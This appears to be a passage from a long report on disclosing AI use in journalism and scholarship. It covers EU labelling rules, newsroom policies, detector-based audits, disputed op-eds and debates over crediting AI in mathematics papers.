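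Outsiders also can't check that the review took place. Established media companies can rely on existing editorial procedures. Other signatories of the code must describe their review process and name who is responsible, but don't have to document the review of each text. Barnes & Thornburg tells its clients that the label is unnecessary after "genuine, documented" review. This is more cautious than the code but probably good advice, because without a record a regulator would struggle to tell whether an editor spent an hour on a summary or just clicked "approve".

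The case for the exemption is that responsibility matters more to readers than origin. If the article misquotes the council's treasurer, she needs someone who must correct it, and it matters little to her whether a reporter or a model made the mistake. An "AI" label would not give her anyone to complain to. The exemption also rewards publishers for checking what they print. Without it, the rule would be closer to China's and would put the same label on a carefully checked translation as on a page nobody had read. According to the code's recitals, labels are meant to inform people about artificial origin, not trustworthiness.

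This is a good argument against a compulsory label on the translated body of the council article, where the reporter decided what to say and can defend it. It is weaker for the summary, because checking that every sentence is accurate would not reveal what the assistant had left out. A reader who knew that a machine had chosen what to include might read the full article. The argument also applies only to a legal duty, and Article 50 does not prevent the newspaper from saying what the assistant did.

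AlgoSoc suggested a quality label with data on how the publisher had used AI and what safeguards it had in place, which would cover both origin and responsibility. The research it cites found that certification labels can increase people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, but this does not show that labels help people judge a news story. AlgoSoc therefore recommends testing any such label on users first.

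## What newsrooms declare

EU law allows the town-council newspaper to print the checked summary without a label, so whether readers hear about the assistant depends mostly on the newspaper's own rules. Those rules are still changing. The Society of Professional Journalists has drafted a revision of its voluntary ethics code for American journalists, the first in 12 years. *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (Noveck, 2026) reports that AI was the first reason for the revision.

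### How an editor decides

An editor first has to find out who used which tool, and for what. She then decides whether the use was significant under house policy, makes sure somebody competent has checked the output, and chooses what readers will see.

The policies often leave her to judge what is significant. The Philadelphia Inquirer promises to be clear with readers when AI plays "a significant role in what they see", which may or may not cover a 150-word summary. The Japanese daily Asahi Shimbun adopted more detailed rules in November 2026. According to the trade site Media Innovation, whose article lists its author as "AIbot", they divide AI use into supporting, organising and generating, and readers get an explanation when generation plays a large part. The council article fits these categories awkwardly because the assistant generated every word of the translation without adding a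 fact, and its summary involved both organising and generating.

Editors get little help with checking. CNTI (2026), a research centre on news and technology, reviewed three studies that together covered 97 newsroom AI policies, and found that the policies rarely give practical guidance on tools from outside companies. It gives the example of a translation tool that assumes doctors are men and nurses are women. If the reporter wrote "a médica", meaning a female doctor, and the assistant wrote "the doctor" and then "he", an editor who reads only English would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

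The Cleveland Observer, a small local paper, has a standard disclosure for each use of AI, such as organising records, translation and audio. The one for translation states that AI assisted and that a bilingual editor reviewed the quotes. This is much more informative than "Made with AI", but the council newspaper couldn't copy it because its editor doesn't read Portuguese.

### Translation, summaries, copy-editing and drafting

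In August 2023, the Associated Press (AP) told its journalists not to use generative AI for publishable content, and expected to update this guidance about every three months (Bauder, 2023). It later began trials of AI summaries, headlines and Spanish translations, all edited by humans. America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards* reports that AP promised to indicate clearly when AI had translated a story, because translation can change a story considerably. The promise did not cover summaries or headlines. By July 2026, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), AP journalists could also use AI for early research, transcription, grammar and spelling, provided that a journalist reviewed all output.

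AP's promise is nearly the reverse of the European Commission's guidance for toolmakers, which exempts translations but not summaries. AP seems to worry about unintended changes of meaning, which is sensible when an article's editor can't read the original.

The BBC's guidance contains two rules that don't quite agree. IBC, a broadcasting trade publication, quotes a rule that "any use of AI" in creating, presenting or distributing content must be clear to the audience, and that it may help to explain how and why AI was used. Broadcast, another trade publication, adds that this openness extends to behind-the-scenes uses such as translating news stories. But IBC also reports that the BBC will label AI where audiences might feel misled, for example when AI swaps faces to hide contributors' identities. Using AI to correct a comma falls under the first rule but clearly not the second.

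The New York Times has separate AI rules for staff and freelancers. eWeek's *The Gray Lady On the Cutting Edge* reports that staff may use AI to summarise articles but not to draft or significantly revise them. In principles reproduced by InPublishing, the newspaper asks journalists to tell readers how they created their work and to explain how they limited the risks of any substantial AI use. Freelancers may not use AI to "create, draft, guide, clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase" their writing, according to Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026).

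| Organisation | Translation | Summary | Copy-editing | Drafting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP | Yes, with a notice to readers under its earlier rule | Yes, after a journalist's review | Yes, for grammar and spelling | Not among the uses it lists |
| BBC | Yes, with openness about it | Yes, if the audience can tell | Yes; unclear whether it must say so | A label, as on its AI live text commentaries |
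| New York Times staff | Explanation to readers if the use is substantial | Yes, after an editor's review | Yes, short of significant revision | No |
| New York Times freelancers | No | No | No | No |

Some of these cells are inferences from general rules. The freelance row is the most certain, and under its rule the Times could not publish the council article if the reporter were one of its freelancers. The email that Harrison Dupré saw also bars material that a contributor has put into an AI tool, so the reporter's own Portuguese draft might be a breach once she had pasted it into the assistant.

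It makes sense to give less freedom to people whom editors supervise less, but one of the worst recent errors at the Times came from its own staff. In spring 2026 an article by its Canada bureau chief quoted the opposition leader Pierre Poilievre using words he had never said. Tobitt (2026), in *AI journalism mistakes*, explains that the words came from an AI-generated summary of his views. The staff rules permit such summaries, so the damage came from somebody losing track of which text was a summary.

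### The audit of American newspapers

Outsiders cannot easily tell how often newspapers follow rules like these. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to find out. The team, which included researchers at the University of Maryland and at Pangram Labs, ran Pangram's detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025.

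Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, about 9.1% in total. The total was much higher at smaller, local papers (9.3%) than at papers with a circulation above 100,000 (1.7%). It was 31% for articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, and 8% for articles in English.

The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found a mention of AI in seven. They also report that 94% of the publishers did not disclose AI use, but this figure describes the newspapers' policies, not labels on articles. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public AI policy, 12 had a policy that allowed some uses, and two banned AI-generated content, though Pangram had flagged an article from each of those two.

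#### What detector error does to these numbers

False positives barely affect the 9.1% figure. The researchers ran the detector on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when almost nobody could have used ChatGPT, and it flagged five. The same rate across the whole sample would produce about 190 false flags, roughly 1% of the 17,059 flagged articles. Opinion pieces in national papers may be easier for a detector than local news, but the error rate would have to be many times higher to change the figure substantially.

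Missed cases could matter more. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram on 105 articles from websites that earlier reports had linked to mass-produced AI content, and Pangram missed 31% of them. If it missed the same proportion in newspapers, the true share would be about 13%. This is a rough guess, because nobody confirmed that AI had written all 105 articles, and these websites aren't newspapers.

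The evidence is weaker for any single article. Russell and colleagues also ran 1,000 articles through GPTZero. Its labels matched Pangram's on 98.4% of the articles Pangram had labeled human, but on only 78.4% of those Pangram had labeled AI-generated. The researchers suspect that the two products treat mixed texts differently, and they ask readers not to treat a flag as proof of who wrote an article. The data describe the press as a whole and would be a poor basis for accusing an individual reporter.

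The detector's results also don't show whether the AI use needed disclosing. Some of the "mixed" articles may contain only polishing that the newspaper allows without a note, but that wouldn't account for all the missing disclosures. If the 200 articles had the same composition as the full sample, Pangram had labelled about 115 of them entirely AI-generated, and at most seven of those had a disclosure. Readers also had more reason to be careful with AI-generated articles. The researchers checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human-written, and found at least one false claim in 41% of the AI-generated articles and 5% of the human-written ones.

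This method may almost never detect AI translation. The researchers had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages, and the AI scores fell on average. Most human-written articles were still classified as human, and results were most stable in Portuguese and Spanish. This counts against the earlier guess that a detector would probably flag the English version of the council article. But the test covered only translation out of English, so it doesn't settle the question.

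#### Repeats in 2026

The 2026 conference version of the same paper reports a smaller manual check, which found five disclosures in 100 flagged articles. That rate is slightly higher than seven in 200, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

For the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) repeated part of the audit in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*. He ran a month of guest columns from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal through Pangram, which labelled 10 of the 310 columns as AI and 40 as partly AI, 16% in total. Russell and colleagues had found 4.6% in the same papers' opinion sections a year earlier. Some of the rise may be real, but the earlier figure included staff columnists, who rarely triggered the detector, and Pangram had changed its software in between.

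The Times and the Post both forbid contributors from using AI to write, and together they had 29 of the 50 flagged columns. Albergotti was surprised that the number was so low.

### Four cases of disclosure going wrong

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal published a column by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller that criticised Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for intervening in the bond market. The column did not disclose any use of AI. The economist Claudia Sahm posted a result from the AI detector Pangram that rated it 100% AI, and Druckenmiller told the politics site NOTUS that of course he had used AI. In NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*, he compares this to using a calculator for mathematics. He denied that AI had written the whole piece and said he had rejected many of its suggestions.

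Paul Gigot, who runs the Journal's opinion pages, defended Druckenmiller. Gigot judges a column by whether it reflects the author's original argument and whether the author has the standing to make it. Nover (2026) reports in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* that the Journal said Druckenmiller had broken no policy. So the Journal's policy did not require a label, though readers would have liked one.

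**Ricardo Hausmann's column.** The Financial Times forbids AI in the writing process. Earlier that month, it added a note to a column by Hausmann, a Harvard professor, saying that AI had been used "to condense a longer draft". This may be the best disclosure in any of these cases, because it gives both the task and the stage at which it happened. But the paper added it only after readers had questioned the column, and the note also announced that Hausmann had broken a rule. A reader could reasonably conclude that the argument was suspect, although condensing a professor's own draft is closer to what a sub-editor does.

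The AI detector Pangram labelled a Washington Post column by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, as 100% AI. Schnell told Semafor that the thinking was his, that ChatGPT had refined a few arguments and checked the grammar, and that the Post had then edited the piece several times. He also pointed to evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers like him.

The detector and Schnell could both be partly right. Karr and colleagues found that asking a model to improve a human text can produce something that a detector flags, and a writer may sincerely describe the result as a light check. Without Schnell's drafts, an outsider can't tell whether the detector overstated the machine's part or he understated it. But even by his own account, Schnell would have breached the Post's policy, which requires guest writers to confirm that nobody created or "manipulated"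 the text with AI or editing software. Read literally, that rules out a spelling checker, and probably few contributors could truthfully sign it.

**The blanket disclaimer.** Overstating AI use seems to attract much less attention than understating it, presumably because no reader feels cheated. If the council newspaper put "This article was produced with the help of AI" under every story, including one that a reporter wrote by hand and ran through a spelling checker, the statement would be true but nearly useless. Ready-made sentences about checking are riskier. In one of its lines, the Cleveland Observer tells readers that editors verified all facts against primary sources. If publishing software attached that line automatically, it would appear even when nobody had done the check.

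The distrust of em dashes that Cable described also affects how people write. In *The Druckenmiller op-ed proves AI detection was never the point*, Pachal (2026) admits that he deleted em dashes from his own writing for about a year and a half in case readers thought a chatbot had written it. He cites a study which found that Claude is the only major model that still uses them more than people do, so removing them had made his prose more like ChatGPT's.

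### What editors disagree about

In Columbia Journalism Review's *How Transparent Should I Be About AI?*, Anika Collier Navaroli argues for disclosing every use of AI and does so for her own column. She lists the spelling suggestions in Google Docs and several requests to ChatGPT for synonyms. She also discloses that she falsely remembered reading about a journalist who trained a model on his own blog. Google's AI summary supported the claim, but Gemini could not provide a source when she asked, so she cut it.

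That last item is the best argument for her position. The AI wrote none of the column but nearly introduced a falsehood, and a policy on "AI-generated text" would not have covered that. Most of the list is trivial, however, and news agencies would find her example especially hard to follow because they publish so much. AP produces about 2,000 articles a day, according to News Machines' *How the Associated Press Built its AI Strategy Without Breaking Trust*.

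Others would disclose only substantial uses or those that could mislead. The BBC's narrower rule and the Inquirer's policy both work roughly this way. Russell and colleagues recommend a version of this approach in which newspapers publish three lists: uses that need no disclosure, such as grammar checks; uses that need disclosure, such as summaries and deeper rewrites; and uses that the newspaper forbids, such as generating whole articles. They also want reporters to keep notes of their AI use and contributors to declare theirs when they submit.

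This seems the most workable approach, but it makes the newsroom the judge of what would mislead its own readers, and the newsroom has an interest in deciding that nothing would. Many editors would call using AI to shorten a draft a minor use, but readers of the Hausmann column objected to it.

Gigot thinks the byline already carries the responsibility. Druckenmiller said more bluntly, "My name is on the piece. It's my message." In O'Driscoll and McGreal's terms, Druckenmiller is the principal, and it doesn't matter much who or what wrote the sentences. Albergotti hints at a precedent when he remarks that some of the unflagged columns may have come from "an underling". Readers who accept that a senator uses a speechwriter would need to explain why they object to a billionaire using a chatbot.

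The argument depends on an accountable person behind the name. Gigot could vouch for Druckenmiller because the Journal had known him for years. The Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column by a contributor who did not exist, and according to Tobitt the paper became suspicious only when the invoice carried a different name. A byline gives readers little assurance if nobody has checked it, and small newspapers that take unsolicited columns may not know their contributors.

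It also works better for opinion than for news. Readers of the bond-market column wanted to know what Druckenmiller thought, while readers of the council article want to know what happened at the meeting. This may be why the Journal's union and some of its news staff worried about the precedent, although LoGiurato (2026), in *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon*, doesn't give their reasons. The union at the Times, which represents 1,500 people, also sent a letter calling the paper's AI policies inadequate after a freelance critic used AI in a book review (Bolies, 2026).

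Pachal thinks critics of the Druckenmiller column objected to how little effort went into it. Nobody, he writes, argued that it was wrong. If he is right, even a precise label wouldn't have satisfied the critics, since it would have confirmed their complaint.

### What readers say they want

Surveys give some support to every position on disclosure except leaving it to the byline. Russell and colleagues cite the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, by Newman and colleagues, in which only 19% of people were comfortable with AI-generated news and only 30% with news of mixed authorship. They also cite the Pew Research Center's finding that 76% of Americans think it is important to know whether AI produced what they are reading.

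OpenNews' *Creating a Public AI Policy for Your Newsroom* likewise concludes from several studies that audiences want journalists to disclose AI use. It adds that audiences already assume newsrooms use generative AI, whether or not they do. Some readers may therefore suspect AI use in unlabelled articles rather than take them all for human work, in which case a newspaper that doesn't say its journalists wrote an article without AI may not get credit for it.

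In another Pew survey that Russell and colleagues cite, 56% of Americans said they would be less confident in an article if they knew AI had written it. Together, the surveys suggest that many people want the label but would think less of the article because of it.

Surveys are less useful for deciding which uses of AI to disclose. "Mixed authorship" in a questionnaire could mean the council reporter's translation, or a press release that a model rewrote and an editor skimmed. Someone might be comfortable with the first but not the second, and a single percentage can't show that difference. These figures also don't show whether anyone wants to be told about spelling suggestions. A newsroom could find out by showing its readers a few sample notes, such as "translated from Portuguese by AI, checked by the reporter", and asking which they would miss.

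## What scholars declare

Academic publishers agree with one another more than newsrooms do. Most don't accept an AI system as an author and require the human authors to declare how they used one. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, date this rule to 2023, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which both advise journals, adopted it.

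COPE's reason is that AI tools "cannot take responsibility" for a paper, as quoted in *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity. When a reader finds an error, somebody has to explain it, correct it or withdraw the paper. A model can draft the reply, but nobody can hold it accountable for what the reply says.

Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, extends the argument to systems that can carry out research on their own. Such a system might do work that would earn a person authorship, but Pennock still excludes it because it can't bear moral responsibility. Pennock says the scientists who use it have a duty to oversee it carefully, disclose its contribution accurately, and answer for the work when colleagues or the public raise concerns.

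Under this rule a model never appears in the byline, even if it found the main result, so the declaration may be the only public record of what it did. The rule also assumes that whoever signs the paper can answer for it, which isn't always true.

### Language editing and everything else

Publishers differ mostly over language editing, and they revise their wording often. The table gives the ICMJE's 2024 recommendations, COPE's 2023 position, the policies of *Nature* and *Science* as of 2025, and the 2025 rules for ordinary papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. The last row comes from the *Abstract Submission Guidelines* (2025) for the 2026 meeting of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR).

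| Policy | Language editing | Substantive use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICMJE | Declare in the acknowledgements | Declare in the methods, for data collection, analysis or figures |
| COPE | Declare the tool and how the authors used it | The same |
| *Nature* | No declaration for AI-assisted copy-editing of human text | Declare in the methods |
| *Science* | Declare in the cover letter and acknowledgements | Also give the tool, its version and the full prompt |
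| NeurIPS | No declaration | Declare if the model is an important, original or non-standard part of the method |
| AACR abstracts | No statement for revising or translating the author's own text | One sentence for any new text; the methods for any use in the study itself |

So an author who had a model polish a paragraph would have to declare it at *Science* but not at *Nature*. What must be declared also depends on the format. AACR wants authors to declare any editing service or technology in the acknowledgements of full manuscripts, according to Enago's *American Association for Cancer Research AI Guidelines*. If the council reporter's article were an AACR abstract, she would have to mention the assistant's summary but not its translation, which is close to where the European Commission draws the line for toolmakers. In an AACR manuscript, she would have to mention both.

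Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks publishers should drop exemptions for "light editing" because the term has no clear boundaries, as he argues in Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*. Experiments by Karr and colleagues support him, since a request to refine an abstract often changed it enough to trigger a detector. But without any exemption, most papers would carry the same disclosure, as uninformative as a newspaper's blanket disclaimer.

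NeurIPS has moved in Glynn's direction, at least for position papers, which argue for a point of view. In 2026 the organisers of that track used Pangram to help enforce a rule on AI-generated text, which affected 178 submissions (18.4%). NeurIPS explains that AI text is often slick but can differ from what the authors meant, and that submitting it leaves reviewers to check it.

Some substantive uses of AI leave no trace in the wording. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) had the same model write reviews of food systems research from two selections of the same 280 papers, which overlapped by only about 20%. The review based on the model's selection was mainstream and politically neutral, while the one based on the researchers' selection was critical and attentive to power, though nobody had asked for either approach. This was a qualitative comparison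 on one topic, but it shows that the choice of sources can affect a review's perspective. A scholar who let a model choose her sources but wrote every sentence herself could truthfully report that she did not use AI to write.

Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, objects that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which of their choices it shaped. Trattner proposes that researchers keep a short record while they work. The record would cover the selection of papers, but authors would have to do more than most do now.

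### How many authors declare

He and Bu made the largest comparison of declared and estimated AI use, covering 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required authors to disclose AI use, 1,529 had no policy on it, 27 banned it and two allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure.

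To estimate use, they counted adjectives in the abstracts. Language models favour some adjectives more than people do, so the mix of adjectives in a large group of abstracts gives an estimate of how much of the text is AI-written. If α is the AI share, the expected frequency of each adjective w is:

$$P(w) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{human}}(w) + \alpha\,P_{\text{AI}}(w)$$

He and Bu estimated α by choosing the value that best fits the observed words. The estimate rose steeply from 2023, at about the same rate in journals with and without an AI policy.

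He and Bu searched 164,579 full papers for relevant keywords and had a language model check whether each passage declared AI help with writing. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023, 76 declared it, or about 0.1%. The rate rose to 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, and they estimated the ratio of use to disclosure in that quarter at about 40 to 1. Together these figures imply an α of about 17%.

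The ratio compares α, which describes a group of texts, with the disclosure rate, which counts papers. An α of 17% could mean that AI wrote 17% of the abstracts in full or 17% of each abstract. In the second case, only about one in 230 papers that used AI disclosed it. The method also can't distinguish polishing from drafting, so some authors who disclosed nothing may not have used AI in a way their journal wanted disclosed.

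The count of declarations may also be too low, because it covers only statements in the methods or acknowledgements. Elsevier's 2023 instructions, reproduced in *Bibliometric Analysis of Publisher and Journal Instructions to Authors on Generative-AI* (2023), put the declaration in a separate section before the references, and a few journals collect it in a cover letter that readers never see. These problems could change the ratio a lot, but probably not enough to close a gap this large.

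In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran Pangram's detector on 46,500 abstracts submitted to ten American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) journals from 2021 to 2024. It flagged 23% of the 2024 abstracts (2,749 of 11,959) and 10% of the methods sections. False positives explain almost none of the flagged abstracts, because the detector flagged only 40 of 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT existed, and the same rate in 2024 would produce about 26 false flags.

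AACR required authors to declare AI use when they submitted. According to a *Nature* report quoted in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025), fewer than 25% did. This is presumably a share of the authors whose text the detector flagged, since 25% of all authors would be roughly as many as used AI.

| | He and Bu | AACR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texts | 5.2 million abstracts; 75,172 full papers for declarations | 46,500 abstracts |
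| Method | Adjective frequencies across groups of papers | A detector's score for each text |
| Estimated use | About 17% in early 2025 | 23% of abstracts in 2024 |
| Declared use | 0.43% of papers in early 2025 | Under 25%, probably of flagged authors |

AACR's authors seem to have declared AI use far more often than those in He and Bu's study, perhaps because AACR asked them directly at submission. Still, most of them didn't declare any. Some may have feared a penalty, or not thought that their use counted. Authors at institutions outside English-speaking countries were more than twice as likely to have flagged text, but Evanko and Di Natale couldn't distinguish generated text from translated or edited text. Some of the authors who declared nothing may, like the council reporter, have written their own text and had a model put it into English.

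Detectors also miss AI use that authors declare. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), a study of open-access medical articles, found that its detector flagged only 40% of the papers that declared using a language model. The rest may have contained too little AI text to reach the study's 10% threshold, or the detector may have missed it. There were too few declarations to tell which, but estimates like AACR's are probably closer to a minimum than to the true rate of use.

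The 2026 figures are higher and hard to compare with each other. Nature's *Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help* (2026) covers papers published in December 2025. unslop (2026), which makes a detector, scored the full text of 12,750 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and found that about a third of new ones read as machine-written. It set its threshold so that 0.4% of papers from before ChatGPT would exceed it. One explanation for the gap is that a few characteristic words can count as "signs of AI help", whereas a paper needs many more to read as machine-written. Scores also depend on which part of a paper is tested. In one example from unslop, an abstract scored below 20% but the full text scored above 70%, which suggests that studies of abstracts, including He and Bu's, may understate AI use.

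### Mathematics

Mathematicians declare AI use much more often. Abrishami (2026), writing for the research group Epoch AI, reports in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* that the share rose from 4% in April to 25% in August. In August, 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

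De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, checked one week of September preprints in two fields by hand. Of 152 papers, 53 declared that AI had helped with the mathematics, eight declared only help with language, typesetting or figures, six declared no AI use, and 85 said nothing. De Bie thinks the count of 53 probably underestimates actual use. He also wrote to every paper's authors, and several promised to add a statement.

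These authors posted their statements before any journal asked for one, whereas most of AACR's flagged authors did not disclose their AI use when asked. This may be because in mathematics the model often helps find the proof, and colleagues will want to know how the author found it. An author who used a model only to polish her English has less to explain.

Mathematicians disagree about what a disclosure statement should contain. De Bie wants authors to say which models helped with which theorems, and how. He warns that "proofreading" is ambiguous in mathematics, where it can mean checking the argument. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would normally describe only what the tools did, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof, without advertising a product. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements.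 In his own, he mentions that a model reminded him of words when he could recall only their definitions.

#### Who signs a proof that AI found

In May 2026 OpenAI listed itself as the only author of a paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a question about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. When Computational Complexity named the employees who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result. According to Quanta's November article, Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

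A company can answer for a paper because it can correct or withdraw it, but readers still don't learn which person understands the proof. Listing Claude as an author breaks COPE's rule, though the rule binds journals, not a company that posts its own results.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published in June 2026 with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, takes the opposite position. It holds that results belong to specific authors, who take the credit and are responsible for their correctness. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* reports thousands of signatories. Some mathematicians declined to sign because they would sometimes credit an AI system that had produced a valid proof. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* replies that the declaration's insistence on human authors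 is a political position and doesn't follow from an abstract concept of authorship. That seems right, and it makes the disagreement easier to understand, since people can decide that authors should be human without proving that a model can't be one.

Computer-checked proofs also weaken the argument from accountability. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with Claude. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, describes a four-page announcement and a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so nobody has to take an author's word that the steps are valid. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem, credit earlier work and explain the idea. The *Leiden Declaration* objects that models often fail to cite the human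 work they draw on.

Much of the dispute is about credit, which is separate from responsibility. Guo would subtract from a paper's human merit everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Credit for a proof would then depend on the tools available when someone judges it. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want the profession to care less about who was first. Students have more reason to worry about credit. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that several thousand people signed a letter against a problem-solving contest at Caltech, partly out of fear that "AI companies will take credit" for undergraduates' work.

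### The lemma that AI supplied

A declaration can be useful whichever side wins this argument, as long as it describes the work precisely. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, propose a way to do this for information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. They ask authors to report four stages separately:

| Stage | What authors would report |
| --- | --- |
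| Formulation | Whether people set the problem, AI refined it or AI proposed it |
| Solution | Whether the AI answered a short prompt, worked in a long exchange or ran an automated search |
| Verification | Who checked the reasoning (nobody, the authors, an independent expert or a proof-checking program) and, separately, how rigorous any calculations are |
| Articulation | Whether the explanation is AI text, an AI draft that the authors revised or the authors' own account |

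Within a paper, authors would name the components that AI supplied, such as a construction, a counterexample or a lemma (a smaller result used to prove a larger one). A half-page lemma may remove the main obstacle to a theorem, so a lemma's length is a poor guide to how prominently authors should disclose it. Tian and Narayanan reject percentages for the same reason. Counting time, words, proof steps or originality would give very different numbers.

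They also distinguish who produced a result from whether it has been verified. An AI's lemma is still an AI contribution after the authors have checked it thoroughly. If nobody has checked the lemma, a theorem that depends on it is unverified, even if the authors wrote the rest of the proof carefully.

One of their cases is a paper by Durcik, Fraccaroli and Roos on an inequality about noisy communication channels. The researchers reduced the problem to a simpler inequality in three variables, and GPT models contributed substantially to its proof in long discussions with them. OpenAI's Codex wrote the Lean proofs under the researchers' supervision, and they wrote the Lean theorem statements and the manuscript themselves.

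AI's share of the words in this paper would be close to zero. Under a policy that covered only writing, there would be nothing to declare, and a label such as "AI-assisted" would make it look as if AI had only corrected the grammar. Tian and Narayanan's version gives much more information. People set the problem, AI helped to prove the decisive inequality, Lean checked the argument, and the authors wrote the explanation. The remaining risk is that the Lean statements don't mean what the paper claims. The scale has no level for checking this, as Tian and Narayanan acknowledge, though it helps here that people wrote the statements.

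The scale can also show that a result hasn't been fully checked. Dimitris Papailiopoulos posted a result on the capacity of a channel that loses bits, with AI agents doing most of the reasoning and drafting. Rigorous calculations support part of it, but he said that he did not fully understand the proof. Tian and Narayanan therefore infer that nobody had fully checked the reasoning when he released it, and they treat the result as provisional. COPE's rule would accept him as the author because he is a person and takes responsibility, but a reader who wants to build on the theorem also needs to know that he couldn't vouch for every step.

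The proposal depends on authors writing down what happened, and even those who disclose AI use often write too little. Of the 24 entries in Tian and Narayanan's table, 11 don't have enough information to classify how the AI worked on the solution, and nine don't show who checked the reasoning. Their own disclosure mentions AI help with drafting "portions of the manuscript" without identifying them. Some authors won't be able to give more detail, because a long exchange with a model can mix its ideas with theirs until nobody can separate them. In those cases, Tian and Narayanan would accept a description of the whole collaboration.

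CTAN's *mathAIdisclose*, a 2026 add-on for the typesetting system that mathematicians use, lets authors attach a disclosure to an individual lemma or theorem. News articles are harder to divide into parts, but the council newspaper could still give separate disclosures for the translation and the summary and name who checked each one.

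## Why authors under-report and readers misread

A disclosure can fail because the author leaves something out or because the reader misunderstands an accurate statement. Most authors in the newspaper and journal studies left something out. Authors under-report partly because they fear the consequences, but also because they hesitate to credit software and forget what it contributed.

### Crediting a person and crediting a machine

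*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2022 study that asked 30 people to produce four postcards from New York and post them on a website. Each person wrote one by hand, made one by editing up to 30 words of an AI draft, picked one from three AI texts, and accepted one AI text unchanged. Participants mostly felt that the three AI-made cards belonged to the AI, but for each kind of AI card, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI in the author field. One participant called the AI "really just a tool to say what the writer wants to say". Another thought that friends would take offence at the lack of effort.

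In December the researchers gave 96 new participants two texts written by an AI, but presented one as the work of a human ghostwriter called Sasha. This time participants chose the authors from a list that included the AI and Sasha. Of the 96, 71 credited the AI for the text presented as its own, and 79 credited Sasha for the other. The paper reports this gap as highly significant, but the paired test it names could not give a result that strong from these counts, and a difference of eight people out of 96 is modest.

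The difference between the two forms was much larger. At most 23% of people named the AI in a blank field, while 74% did when it was on a list. The whole difference can't be attributed to the list, since the participants were different and ChatGPT had launched in between. But authors in the cancer journals, whom the publisher asked directly, also seem to have declared AI use more often than authors elsewhere.

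Both forms had only an author field. Academic publishers require people to leave AI out of that field, so a participant who did so was not necessarily hiding anything, and she had nowhere else to mention the AI. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people fill in bylines than of how willing they are to disclose AI use.

He, Houde and Weisz (2025) surveyed 155 employees of one large technology company for *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* Nearly a third of them worked on generative AI. Each imagined writing a document with a partner, either an AI system or a colleague, and said how much credit the partner deserved for various contributions. On the resulting scale, −3 means no credit, 0 means equal authorship and +3 means sole authorship by the partner.

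| Partner's contribution | AI | Colleague | Effect size (r) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correcting spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 | 0.47 |
| Cutting less important ideas | −1.69 | −1.38 | 0.18 |
| Adding new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 | 0.14, not significant |
| Turning notes into cohesive writing | −0.04 | 0.17 | 0.09, not significant |
| Writing half of the text | −0.67 | −0.16 | 0.33 |
| Writing all of the text | 2.05 | 2.70 | 0.31 |

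The employees usually gave the AI less credit than a colleague for the same work. The difference was largest for grammar, where they acknowledged a colleague but not the AI, and smallest for work that shaped the content. They seem to have had a rough sense of which uses matter, similar to the European Commission's distinction between standard editing and summarising.

The survey had no question about translation. The council summary falls somewhere between cutting ideas, which earned the AI an acknowledgement, and turning notes into prose, which earned it equal authorship. Opinions on the second task varied widely, so the reporter and her editor could easily disagree about how much credit the assistant deserved.

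### When writers and readers think disclosure is necessary

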